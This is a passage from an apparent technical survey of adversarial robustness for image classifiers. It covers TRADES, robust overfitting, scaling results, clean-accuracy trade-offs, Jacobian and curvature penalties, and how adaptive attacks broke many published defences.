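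On CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 8/255, TRADES with β = 1 reached 88.6% clean accuracy and 49.1% accuracy against 20-step PGD. Raising β to 6 lowered clean accuracy to 84.9% and raised accuracy against PGD to 56.6%. The β = 6 model later scored 53.1% against the stronger AutoAttack suite, still a clear improvement on the 2017 network. TRADES became a standard starting point for later work. It balances clean accuracy and robustness with a weighted sum, but Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* that a weighted average of clean and adversarial loss does not give the best available trade-off.

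### Robust overfitting

In 2020 Rice, Wong and Kolter found that much of the apparent progress since 2017 was due to when researchers stopped training. When they repeated PGD training on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on test images reached 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even as robust accuracy on the training images kept improving. They called this robust overfitting. Plain PGD training, stopped at the right moment, matched nearly all the later refinements, including TRADES.

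The training attack keeps working, unlike in catastrophic overfitting. The network learns to resist it on the training images, but that resistance carries over less and less well to new images.

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, trace the problem to the attacker's objective. PGD maximises cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which depends only on the probability given to the correct class. For example, an attack on a ten-class model might be able to produce either of two outputs. In the first, the correct class has just over 10% and the others share the rest almost evenly, so the prediction is still right although the loss is about 2.3. In the second, the correct class has 49% and a single wrong class has 51%, so the prediction is wrong although the loss is only about 0.7. An attacker who maximises the loss picks the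 first output and so fails to cause an error.

Their alternative gives the attacker and defender different objectives. For each wrong class, the attacker finds the perturbation that maximises that class's score minus the correct class's score, then keeps the perturbation with the largest difference. The defender still minimises cross-entropy on the result. If the attacker solves this problem exactly and finds no positive difference, no adversarial example exists in the set. This requires a separate search for every wrong class, nine of them on CIFAR-10. Mianjy and Arora take a similar approach in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, replacing the attacker's loss with a lower bound on the error rate. They prove that training converges, but only for two-layer networks and linearly separable data.

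Robey and colleagues report robustness comparable to that of standard methods, with no robust overfitting. They conclude that the wrong objective causes robust overfitting. Their experiments show that changing the objective can remove it, but they do not rule out a shortage of training images as another cause. Later work also reduced robust overfitting by adding generated images.

### What scale has bought

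The largest gains since 2019 have come from more data and larger networks. That year, Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled photographs to the 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set and used an ordinary classifier to label them. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose to about 59.5%. Later teams used synthetic images instead. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, from 2023, used up to 50 million images from an image generator. Wang (2026) re-evaluated its model in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* and found 93.4% clean and 71.3% robust accuracy.

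In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues studied how robustness depends on model size, the amount of data and the quality of synthetic images. They found that earlier record-holding models had used more computation than their robustness required. By balancing these three factors better, they beat the previous record with about 20% less training computation. Their best model reached about 74% robust accuracy. From their fitted curves, they predict that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off near 90%, so scaling alone becomes impractical well before it eliminates the errors.

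The leader on CIFAR-10 builds on that work. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. As listed in July 2026, its top entry is MeanSparse, with 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, according to *VanillaBench*. MeanSparse modifies a network after adversarial training. It suppresses small variations of internal features around their average values, which removes much of an attacker's effect and little of the useful signal. The starting model was one of Bartoldson's, with 73.7% robust accuracy, so the modification added about 1.6 points. (A figure caption in *VanillaBench* puts the maximum robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 64%, but the paper's own results contradict it.)

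A MeanSparse model also leads on ImageNet, with 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255, half the budget for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which has as many images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, the leading MeanSparse model reaches only 44.78% robust accuracy at 8/255.

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, though there are higher scores elsewhere. Wang replaced the final layer of existing robust networks with one that compares an image's features with a typical example of each class. On CIFAR-10, this raised the robust accuracy of Bartoldson's model from 74.1% to 76.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. For one ImageNet model, tested on 5,000 images, robust accuracy rose from 58.3% to 60.6%. The new layer switches abruptly, which makes gradient-based attacks unreliable, so Wang designed a test that attacks smoother stand-ins for the model.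 The reliability of the gains depends on that test, and the scores are not directly comparable with those on the leaderboard.

### The price in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy without giving an undefended model's score for comparison. *VanillaBench* adds this comparison for all 186 models on four RobustBench leaderboards. Its reference points include the best published score, the median, and the median of the top ten, each calculated with and without models that used extra training data. It also compares each robust model with the best undefended model available in the year it was published, and with an undefended model of the same or a similar architecture.

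The table shows the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points. The last column includes only models with an undefended score for exactly the same architecture, with the number of models in brackets.

| Dataset and budget | Models | Best | Median | Matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.6 | −7.9 (41) |
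| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 | −4.0 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 | −24.3 | −17.5 | −14.0 (10) |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 | −9.5 | −8.5 | −8.5 (30) |

Comparing robust models with the best undefended model overstates the accuracy lost to robust training, because the models also differ in architecture and training data. On ImageNet, the best undefended model is CoCa, which reaches 91.0% after pretraining on billions of images, and the filter for extra data did not remove it. Matching models by publication year changes little, since the best undefended scores are already several years old.

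Matching by architecture is fairer, but 94 of the 184 matches are proxies rather than exact matches. For example, *VanillaBench* compares WideResNet-70-16 with the smaller WideResNet-40-8. Such comparisons can hide some of the accuracy lost to robust training. One robust CIFAR-10 model in the l2 group appears to beat its undefended counterpart by 0.40 points, but no robust model does so among the exact matches.

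On CIFAR-100 the proxies seem to be wrong in the opposite direction. The top model has 75.13% clean accuracy and a stated gap of 20.21 points, which implies a baseline of 95.34%. *VanillaBench* gives that figure for WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10, a much easier task, and gives 80.75% for a similar network on CIFAR-100. The average gap of 17.5 points is therefore probably too large. The 14.0-point figure from exact matches is safer, although it is based on only ten models.

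In the exact matches, adversarial training lowers accuracy by an average of 4 to 14 points, depending on the dataset and budget. These figures also depend on how well the undefended model was trained. Some of the ImageNet baselines use an older training recipe, which makes robust models look better by comparison and may explain why one robust model appears to beat its baseline by 0.39 points.

### Whether the trade-off is inherent

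Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in 2019 that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, and proved it for a constructed dataset. In this dataset, one feature agrees with the correct label with probability p, and many others each carry a very weak signal. A classifier that averages the weak features can be almost perfect on clean data, but an attacker who shifts each of them by twice its signal makes them all point to the wrong class. Any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p). If p is 95%, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, while one that uses only the reliable feature has 95% clean and robust accuracy.

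The proof shows that a trade-off can be inherent in the data, but not that it is inherent in photographs, which may contain enough features that small changes cannot reverse. *The Enemy of My Enemy Is My Friend* (2023) instead attributes the loss of clean accuracy to limited data and model capacity. Results on CIFAR-10 partly support this. Between the 2017 network and MeanSparse, clean accuracy rose from 87.3% to 93.6% while robust accuracy rose from under 46% to over 75%, so much of the early loss was avoidable. For a given network and dataset, though, designers still have to choose between clean and robust accuracy, as the settings of β in TRADES and Wang's results show. Among the CIFAR-10 models that *VanillaBench* lists for the 8/255 budget, MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, comes closest to the clean accuracy of the best undefended model, at 4.27 points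 behind.

Pang and colleagues argued in 2022 that the trade-off may come from the definition of robustness. The standard objective requires the same answer everywhere in the perturbation set, even where the true class probabilities change, so a model that tracked those probabilities perfectly would count as insufficiently robust. They proposed measuring error against the true probabilities at each perturbed point, which would make a perfectly accurate model perfectly robust too.

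Bartoldson and colleagues found evidence that the definition of the perturbation set matters at the usual budget of 8/255. In a small study, they showed people the perturbed images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. Some of the perturbed images no longer matched their original labels. Training a model to keep the old label on such an image teaches it a wrong answer. A better search only finds more of these images, so the remedy is to use a different perturbation set.

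## Penalties on the Jacobian and on curvature, 1992 to 2026

PGD training uses most of its computation to search for perturbed inputs. Another family of defences leaves the training images unchanged and penalises the network's sensitivity to small changes in them. The designer does not have to name an attack or a perturbation set, but must still choose a norm and a strength for the penalty, and these play the same role as the norm and the budget in adversarial training.

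### From double backpropagation to a cheap estimate

Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun published the first such penalty in 1992, two decades before researchers found adversarial examples for neural networks. Their method, double backpropagation, adds the squared length of the input gradient to the training loss. One backward pass computes the derivative of the loss with respect to the input. A second computes how the size of that derivative depends on the weights, so that training can reduce it. According to *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (Chan, Tay and colleagues, 2019), the aim was better accuracy on ordinary test data.

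Shixiang Gu and Luca Rigazio turned the idea into a defence in 2014 by penalising the sensitivity of each layer. In 2017 Andrew Ross and Finale Doshi-Velez went back to penalising the input gradient of the whole network. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues noted in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) that such methods either had not produced much robustness on complex datasets or had not been tested extensively.

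A penalty on the gradient of the loss can also fail to keep the Jacobian small. With cross-entropy, the input gradient is a sum of the Jacobian's rows, each weighted by the error in one predicted probability. If a network gives the correct class a probability of 99.9%, none of those errors exceeds 0.001, so the gradient can be tiny even when the Jacobian is large. Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, give this as a reason to penalise the Jacobian instead.

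*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) reports measurements on an undefended ImageNet network that suggest the loophole exists. Under ten-step PGD, the network still classified 0.25% of the photographs correctly. The absolute values of the gradient entries summed to 0.03 on average for those photographs, compared with about 3,000 for photographs where the attack succeeded. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to zero, so the tiny gradients had apparently hampered PGD without making the network any more robust on those photographs.

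Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, penalised the Jacobian J through its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

$$\|J(x)\|_F^2=\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i}\right)^2.$$

Here z_c is the score for class c, before the network converts scores to probabilities. To first order, the smallest l2 change that alters a correct prediction has length at least

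$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\,\|J(x)\|_F}\;\min_{k\neq k^*}\,|z_{k^*}-z_k|,$$

where k* is the correct class. If the correct class leads by 4 and the norm is 2, the bound is about 1.4, and halving the norm doubles it. The lead matters as much as the norm, however. Dividing every score by ten would divide the norm by ten without moving a single decision boundary. The ordinary training loss works against this kind of shrinkage, because it rewards a large lead.

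Jakubovitz and Giryes added the penalty in a second phase, after ordinary training. On MNIST it cut the Jacobian's average norm from 0.14 to about 0.03. They reported that the penalty worked better than adversarial training did against FGSM and DeepFool, an early attack that repeatedly steps towards the nearest decision boundary. This is weak evidence by later standards, because they used single-step adversarial training and FGSM is a single-step attack.

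Computing the norm exactly takes one backward pass per class, which means a thousand passes for each ImageNet photograph. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, replaced these with a random estimate. For C classes, the algorithm draws a random vector v of length one with C entries, mixes the class scores in those proportions, and runs one backward pass on the mixture. The result is vᵀJ. Averaged over all directions, vvᵀ equals the identity matrix divided by C, so

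$$\|J(x)\|_F^2 = C\;\mathbb{E}_v\big[\|v^\top J(x)\|_2^2\big].$$

A single v gives a noisy estimate, but the noise largely averages out over a batch of images. With 100 images per batch, training a digit classifier with one random vector per image gave almost the same results as training with the exact computation. The random vector mixes the outputs rather than selecting input directions, and the penalty covers all input directions equally.

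Hoffman and colleagues found that training with a Jacobian penalty took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training on a small MNIST network, and at most about twice as long in the other cases they measured. A ten-step PGD update takes about eleven times as much computation as an ordinary update. On MNIST, the penalty reduced the Jacobian's norm from 32.9 to 1.1 and left clean accuracy at 99%.

### The link to adversarial training

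For a small perturbation δ, the loss changes by approximately g·δ, where g is the input gradient. Hölder's inequality limits this product:

$$g\cdot\delta \;\le\; \|g\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p \;\le\; \epsilon\,\|g\|_q, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

Some δ within the budget always reaches the limit, which proves the first-order rule given earlier: the worst loss is about the clean loss plus ε‖g‖_q. The norm applied to g is the dual of the norm that limits the attacker. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used this to match older penalties with attacks. Training on an equal mixture of clean and perturbed loss amounts to adding (ε/2)‖g‖_q to the clean loss. FGSM training therefore penalizes the sum of the absolute gradient entries, and double backpropagation corresponds to training against l2 attacks, though Drucker and LeCun squared the norm. Wu and Li derived similar results for the Jacobian, which they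 tested only on MNIST. Its squared Frobenius norm gives an approximate upper limit on the damage from l2 attacks, and the sum of its absolute entries gives one for l-infinity attacks.

So a designer who chooses a gradient penalty also chooses a norm. In *Bridging Optimal Transport and Jacobian Regularization by Optimal Trajectory*, Le, Tariq and Woo (2023) used strong attacks to compare three ways of training the same wide network on CIFAR-10: Hoffman and colleagues' penalty alone, PGD training, and TRADES. The two adversarial methods used l-infinity perturbations.

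| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, l-infinity 8/255 | PGD, l2 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian penalty | 85.0% | 20.5% | 61.0% |
| PGD training | 86.5% | 45.8% | 55.9% |
| TRADES | 84.7% | 52.1% | 61.0% |

The penalised network did less than half as well as the PGD-trained one against l-infinity attacks, but better against l2 attacks, which the Frobenius norm limits. The same reversal appeared on CIFAR-100, where the penalised network scored 8.1% under AutoAttack and 37.8% under the l2 attack, compared with 23.3% and 31.4% for the PGD-trained network. On CIFAR-10, TRADES equalled the penalty under the l2 attack without giving up l-infinity robustness, so the choice of norm cannot be the penalty's only flaw.

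Small gradients did not guarantee robustness either. Le and colleagues found that the average derivative of the loss per pixel value was 0.0105 in the penalised network and 0.0158 in the PGD-trained one, even though the penalised network was less robust. One possible reason is that the correct class had a smaller lead in the penalised network, which would bring the decision boundary closer for the same slope. Another is that the loss does not rise linearly.

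### When the loss curves

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues worked out what happens when the loss has a curvature ν as well as a slope. Suppose the loss has to rise by an amount c before the prediction changes, and the gradient, of length s, points in the direction of greatest curvature. The attacker then has to move a distance α that satisfies

$$s\,\alpha+\tfrac12\,\nu\,\alpha^2=c.$$

If c = 1 and the slope s = 1, the attacker has to move a distance of 1 when there is no curvature, 0.5 when the curvature is 4, and 0.25 when it is 24. If a gradient penalty reduces the slope to 0.1, the distance grows from 1 to 10 on the straight surface, but only from 0.25 to 0.28 on the surface with a curvature of 24. The penalty helps little in the second case because the loss still climbs steeply after a flat start.

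The assumption about the gradient's direction is reasonable for robust networks. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature was 0.43 in an ordinary network and 0.90 after fine-tuning on adversarial examples. Two random directions in a space of this size would have a cosine of about 0.02.

The same fine-tuning greatly reduced the curvature of the loss. To find out whether this caused the robustness or merely accompanied it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalised curvature directly and generated no adversarial examples at all. Their method, CURE, compares the gradient at the image with the gradient a short distance h away:

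$$\big\|\nabla_x L(x+hz)-\nabla_x L(x)\big\|_2^2,\qquad z=\frac{\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x))}{\|\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x))\|_2}.$$

The distance has to be finite. Many networks consist of linear pieces, and the curvature of the scores inside each piece is exactly zero, so only a comparison across several pieces can detect the bending. The direction z is the FGSM direction, and the algorithm recomputes it from the current network at every update. One direction per image is enough in practice because only a few of the 3,072 possible curvature values are large. (GradAlign also compares gradients at two points, but ignores their lengths.)

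After twenty epochs of CURE, an ordinary wide network that had no robustness reached 83.1% clean accuracy and 41.4% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network scored 87.3% and 45.8% on the same tests. On the smaller ResNet-18, CURE reached 36.3% under attack, against 43.7% for PGD training. The penalty needs two backward passes, while a strong training attack needs about ten. A 100-step test attack lowered the wide network's accuracy only to 41.1%, and an attack that used no gradients did less damage than PGD, so there was little sign of gradient masking.

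This is good evidence that low curvature causes a large part of the robustness that adversarial training produces. Low curvature does not account for all of it, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that the remaining gap might come from effects beyond the second order or from poorly tuned settings.

### Penalising departures from a straight line

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, dealt with the higher-order effects by measuring how far the loss departs from its straight-line prediction anywhere in the perturbation set S:

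$$\gamma(x)=\max_{\delta\in S}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla_x L(x)\big|.$$

For any allowed δ, the change in the loss is the straight-line prediction plus the error of that prediction, so

$$|L(x+\delta)-L(x)|\;\le\;|\delta\cdot\nabla_x L(x)|+\gamma(x).$$

Unlike the dual-norm formula, this bound holds for perturbations of any size. If both terms on the right are small throughout S, the loss can't rise much anywhere in S. Training penalises both terms at the δ where the straight-line prediction is least accurate.

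Penalising γ alone can be nearly enough, as squared error illustrates. Suppose the loss is half the squared difference between the output and the target, and the output rises at a rate r along some line. The loss then has curvature r² along that line, so it can be nearly straight only if r is close to zero, which also makes it nearly flat. Qin and colleagues proved a similar relation for cross-entropy, up to an approximation error, but found that the gradient term still helped on ImageNet.

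Finding the worst δ requires gradient steps, so the method still searches a perturbation set, as adversarial training does, but with a different objective. Its advantage is that a short search is enough. On CIFAR-10, networks that Qin and colleagues trained adversarially with one or two gradient steps had 0% accuracy under their strongest attack. With two steps and the linearity penalty, accuracy was 44.5%. A short adversarial search can fail when the loss surface becomes highly curved, as in catastrophic overfitting, but the linearity penalty raises the training loss when that happens.

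On ImageNet at 4/255, a network trained with two-step linearity searches had 72.7% clean and 47.0% robust accuracy, compared with 69.2% and 39.7% for adversarial training with 30-step searches. Linearity training took 7 hours on 128 Google TPU cores, and adversarial training took 36. The scores come from only 1,000 test images, but the seven-point difference in robust accuracy is too large to be explained by the small sample. The margin was smaller on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy was 52.8% with the linearity penalty, 50.5% with TRADES and 49.8% with adversarial training. The strongest attack in these CIFAR-10 tests, which targeted every wrong class in turn, reduced a published CURE network to 37.6%. Qin and colleagues' own version of CURE, which used a smoother activation function, reached 45.4%.

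The linearity penalty lost its advantage at a budget of 16/255, where robust accuracy was 6.1% with the penalty and 6.3% with adversarial training. Clean accuracy fell to 51.2% with the penalty. The attacked images seemed to contain parts of objects from other classes, and Qin and colleagues concluded that the budget was probably too large for the task to make sense. Because the penalty depends on S, its usefulness is limited by how well S is chosen.

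### A penalty on clean images alone

CURE and the linearity penalty both evaluate the network at points away from the training images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues returned to the plain first-order penalty, which does not, and got much better results than the earlier history would suggest. Their training loss is

$$0.8\,L(x)+1.2\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1,$$

with epsilon set to 4/255 and σ a constant that accounts for the rescaling of pixel values. The l1 norm is the dual of l-infinity, so the formula contains both the norm and the budget of the attack used for testing.

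They applied it to a Swin Transformer, a modern image network, and compared the result with three-step PGD training on the same architecture. The attacked columns give ImageNet accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| PGD training | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

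A batch took 1.85 seconds with the penalty, 2.94 seconds with PGD training and 0.75 seconds with ordinary training. The penalty gave 92% of the robust accuracy of PGD training in about 63% of the time. A slightly stronger penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

This is the strongest evidence for penalties so far, since the dataset is large, the comparison is close and the attack is strong. It also shows that a network's behaviour on clean images can determine most of its robustness to small perturbations of them. But the gap between the penalized and PGD-trained networks widens with the perturbation budget, as the first-order argument predicts. The near-ties at 1/255 and 2/255 may overstate the penalty's effectiveness, because the PGD-trained network was trained for 4/255. Under 100-step PGD, the gap stayed below ten points up to 32/255, where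 both networks have little accuracy left.

The result also depends on the network's activation function, the non-linear step between layers. ReLU, for many years the usual choice, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained three versions of an older network, ResNet-50, that differed only in their activation function.

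| Activation | Gradient penalty: clean | Gradient penalty: AutoAttack | PGD training: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 31.6% |
| GeLU (smooth) | 60.3% | 30.0% | 32.6% |
| SiLU (smooth) | 61.8% | 30.6% | 33.4% |

To reduce a gradient, the optimiser needs information about how that gradient changes with the weights. In a ReLU network, the gradient changes partly in jumps, which derivatives do not capture. Earlier researchers had suspected this problem but had not measured it. Training also failed if the learning rate started too high or did not adapt to the changing size of the penalty. Both methods started from a network already trained to classify ImageNet, so the comparison does not show how they would perform from scratch.

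These conditions probably explain part of the disagreement with Le and colleagues. They used a WideResNet, which normally has ReLU activations, and their penalty used the Frobenius norm although the attack was l-infinity. Their 20.5% is a fair score for the common form of Jacobian penalty, but not for the best available form.

More recent work on Jacobian penalties has not added a harder test. In *DREG*, Martnishn (2026) ran 960 small experiments on a penalty that acts on each layer separately. Average accuracy was 76.7% with the penalty and 76.3% without it. Some datasets were corrupted with random noise and wrong labels, and Martnishn cautions against extending the results to adversarial perturbations.

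### Uniform and directional penalties

The Frobenius penalty treats all input directions alike, so it doesn't require specifying which ones are dangerous. A linear example shows a drawback of this. Let the target be x₁ + x₂, where the inputs are independent with mean zero and variances 1 and 0.01. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its Jacobian is the pair of weights, so the Frobenius penalty penalizes squared weights, as Hoffman and colleagues point out for linear models.

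With penalties λ₁ and λ₂ on the two squared weights, training minimises

$$(1-w_1)^2\cdot 1+(1-w_2)^2\cdot 0.01+\lambda_1 w_1^2+\lambda_2 w_2^2.$$

Each weight equals its input's variance divided by the sum of that variance and the penalty. A penalty of 0.1 gives 1/1.1 = 0.909 for the first weight and 0.01/0.11 = 0.091 for the second. If an attacker can alter each reading by up to 0.1 while the true total stays the same, the prediction moves by at most 0.1 times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

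| Penalty of 0.1 on | w₁ | w₂ | Mean squared error, clean | Largest shift under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither weight | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.200 |
| Both weights | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.0165 | 0.100 |
| Second weight only | 1 | 0.091 | 0.0083 | 0.109 |
| First weight only | 0.909 | 1 | 0.0083 | 0.191 |

The second input contributes little to ordinary predictions, but an attacker can move it by a full standard deviation. A designer who knows this can penalise the second weight alone and get nearly all the protection of the uniform penalty with half the clean error. If the designer guesses wrong and penalises only the first weight, the clean error is the same but there is almost no protection. The uniform penalty halves the attacker's effect without requiring the designer to know which input is vulnerable, but it also reduces the influence of the first input, which contributes most to ordinary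 predictions.

Even the uniform penalty depends on a prior choice, the units of each input. Suppose someone first rescales the second input to have a variance of 1, a routine step in data preparation. The same penalty of 0.1 now leaves both weights at 0.909 when converted back to the original units, and the largest shift is 0.182. A penalty can treat all directions equally only after the designer has decided what counts as an equal change in each input, which is again the choice of norm.

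In the example, the useful input and the dangerous one were separate. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) argue in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* that image networks have no such separation, because they classify along the same directions in which they are vulnerable.

For each class, they moved images from other classes to the edge of that class's region and measured how the boundary curved there. Averaging over many images gave a set of directions shared by the whole dataset. Moving almost any image along the most positively curved directions pushed it into the class, and the most negatively curved directions pushed it out. Flat directions made hardly any difference. One direction for "frog" looks like a pattern of diamond stripes, and adding it faintly to a photograph of a deer makes the network classify the deer as a frog. People see no connection between the pattern and frogs,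 but the network uses it to recognise real ones, so suppressing the response to such directions must reduce accuracy.

That conclusion is convincing for the ordinarily trained networks they studied, but it does not show that every accurate network has to use the same directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that attacks on a CURE-trained network for house numbers produced images that resembled the attacker's class. A network trained with a penalty can evidently learn features that make more sense to people. But clean accuracy on that dataset fell from 96.3% to 91.1%, so the new features did not fully replace the old ones.

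### Choosing which directions to penalise

Several methods try to avoid the drawbacks of a uniform penalty by penalising sensitivity more selectively. Le and colleagues kept the Jacobian penalty but replaced the random mixture of class scores with a chosen one. Their algorithm perturbs the images with an attack, calculates how the perturbed images' scores would have to change to match those of the clean images, and penalises sensitivity in that direction. On its own, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack by up to 2.5 points over random mixtures. Combined with adversarial training, it reached 52.6% on CIFAR-10, half a point above TRADES. The method finds the direction automatically, but only by running an attack within a chosen perturbation set.

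Chan and colleagues tried to shape the input gradient instead of shrinking it. In adversarially trained networks this gradient looks faintly like the image, while in ordinary networks it looks like noise. They trained a classifier so that a second network could not tell its gradients, after a simple adjustment, from real images. On MNIST, the classifier reached 98.1% accuracy under 40-step PGD with a budget of 0.3 per pixel, while Mądry and colleagues' network scored 93.2% under an attack of the same length and budget. Gradient masking is a serious possibility, because a method that never trains on attacks should not be expected to score five points higher, and PGD follows the same gradients that the training had reshaped.

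Experiments on ImageNet give the underlying idea better support. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network to concentrate its gradients on the edges in each photograph, without penalizing the gradients' size. The network reached 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with zero for ordinary training and 56.1% for PGD training. The designer's advance knowledge here is the belief that a classifier should respond to edges in images.

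*Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025) chooses directions by their correlation with the label. It addresses shortcuts rather than attackers. A shortcut is a feature, such as a background colour, that happens to match the label in the training data but fails elsewhere. An encoder first compresses each image into a list of numbers, trained so that each number captures a separate property. For each property j, the method computes v_j, the absolute correlation between that property and the label across the training batch. It then adds random noise to each property in proportion to v_j and trains the classifier to give the correct answer, and the same answer, with and without the noise.

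Pal and colleagues show that when the noise is small, this amounts to a penalty on the Jacobian and on curvature, with each property weighted by v_j². The classifier therefore becomes least sensitive to the properties that predict the label best. The method does not require anyone to label the shortcuts or supply examples in which they mislead, but it assumes that shortcuts correlate with the label more strongly than genuine features do, and that the encoder has separated the two.

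That assumption may be reasonable for background colours, but it would work poorly for attacks. In the linear example, the squared correlation with the target is 0.99 for the first input and 0.0099 for the second. Scaling the penalty of 0.1 by these figures would penalise the first input a hundred times more heavily than the second. Both weights would end up at about 0.91, and an attacker could still shift the prediction by 0.182, compared with 0.2 without a penalty.

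## Testing the defences with adaptive attackers, from 2016

An attack can fail on an image because the perturbation set contains no harmful change or because the attack missed one, and the measured robust accuracy is the same in both cases. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it and constrained only by the threat model. They point out that one working attack is enough to break a defence, so a defender has to show that no attack works.

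### Distillation and the ten detectors

Defensive distillation, which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015, showed how misleading a test with a static attack can be. It trains a network on another network's class probabilities. During training, the network divides its class scores by a constant, say 100, before converting them to probabilities. It learns larger scores to make up for the division, so when the division is removed at test time, the scores are about a hundred times too large.

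Suppose that in an ordinary network the correct class's score is 5 higher than the runner-up's. The runner-up then has a probability of roughly e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. If distillation stretches the lead to 500, the probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which rounds to zero in standard single precision. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes exactly zero, so an attack that follows it stays where it started. But multiplying every score by the same number doesn't move the decision boundaries. Carlini and Wagner broke the defence in 2016, and Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) recall in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the fix was simply to divide the scores by a large constant before attacking.

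In 2017 Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors, which try to flag perturbed inputs instead of classifying them correctly. They bypassed all ten, mainly by writing attack objectives that took the detector into account. Almost none of these detectors had been published with adaptive tests. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences with such tests rose to a third in 2018 and to nearly all by 2020.

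A detector from 2019, *The Odds are Odd*, shows why the attack's objective matters. It adds random noise to an input and raises an alarm if the class scores shift in an unusual way. PGD tends to produce images that are classified with abnormally high confidence, while attacks that seek the smallest change stop abnormally close to a decision boundary. The detector catches both, with a claimed detection rate of 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked a clean image from another class and searched for a perturbation that gave the input the same class scores as that image. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught at most 17% of the perturbed images, or none once the attack also averaged over the noise.

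### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All were claimed to be robust against an attacker with full access to the model, but none had a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the researchers' term for gradient masking that results from the design of the defence. In single-step adversarial training, the network learns the masking by itself. The table gives accuracy under attack, on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255 unless stated otherwise. A dash means that Athalye and colleagues quote no comparable claim for that defence.

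| Defence | What it does | Claimed | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a string of 0s and 1s | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations (ImageNet, l2) | Compresses the image or rebuilds it from clean patches | over 60% | 0% |
| Randomisation (ImageNet) | Resizes and pads the image at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off neurons at random | – | 0% |
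| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs by their distance to neighbours | – | 5% |
| PixelDefend | Cleans the image with a generative model | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN (MNIST, l2) | Redraws the image with a generative model | – | 55% |
| PGD training | Trains on searched perturbations | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training (0.015) | Trains on perturbations from an earlier model | 16% | 15% |

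The developers of the randomisation defence had dismissed an attack over many random patterns as "computationally impossible". Such an attack by Athalye and colleagues worked on every image, even when they counted only perturbations that fooled the classifier ten times out of ten. Defense-GAN held up best of the seven, partly because its generative model redraws images imperfectly. The attackers found adversarial images that the model could itself produce, so a perfect version of the defence would have let them through. The imperfect redrawing made more than half of the attacks fail.

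The robustness claimed for PGD training held up because the method adds nothing that could mask gradients. It changes only the weights of an ordinary network, and the attack used in training is close to what an informed attacker would try. Mądry and colleagues had also run the checks for gradient masking that Athalye's group recommends. Attackers still fooled the network on about half of the images, but its developers had not claimed better. The result applies only within the stated l-infinity budget, and Athalye and colleagues warn that such training gives limited protection under other distance measures.

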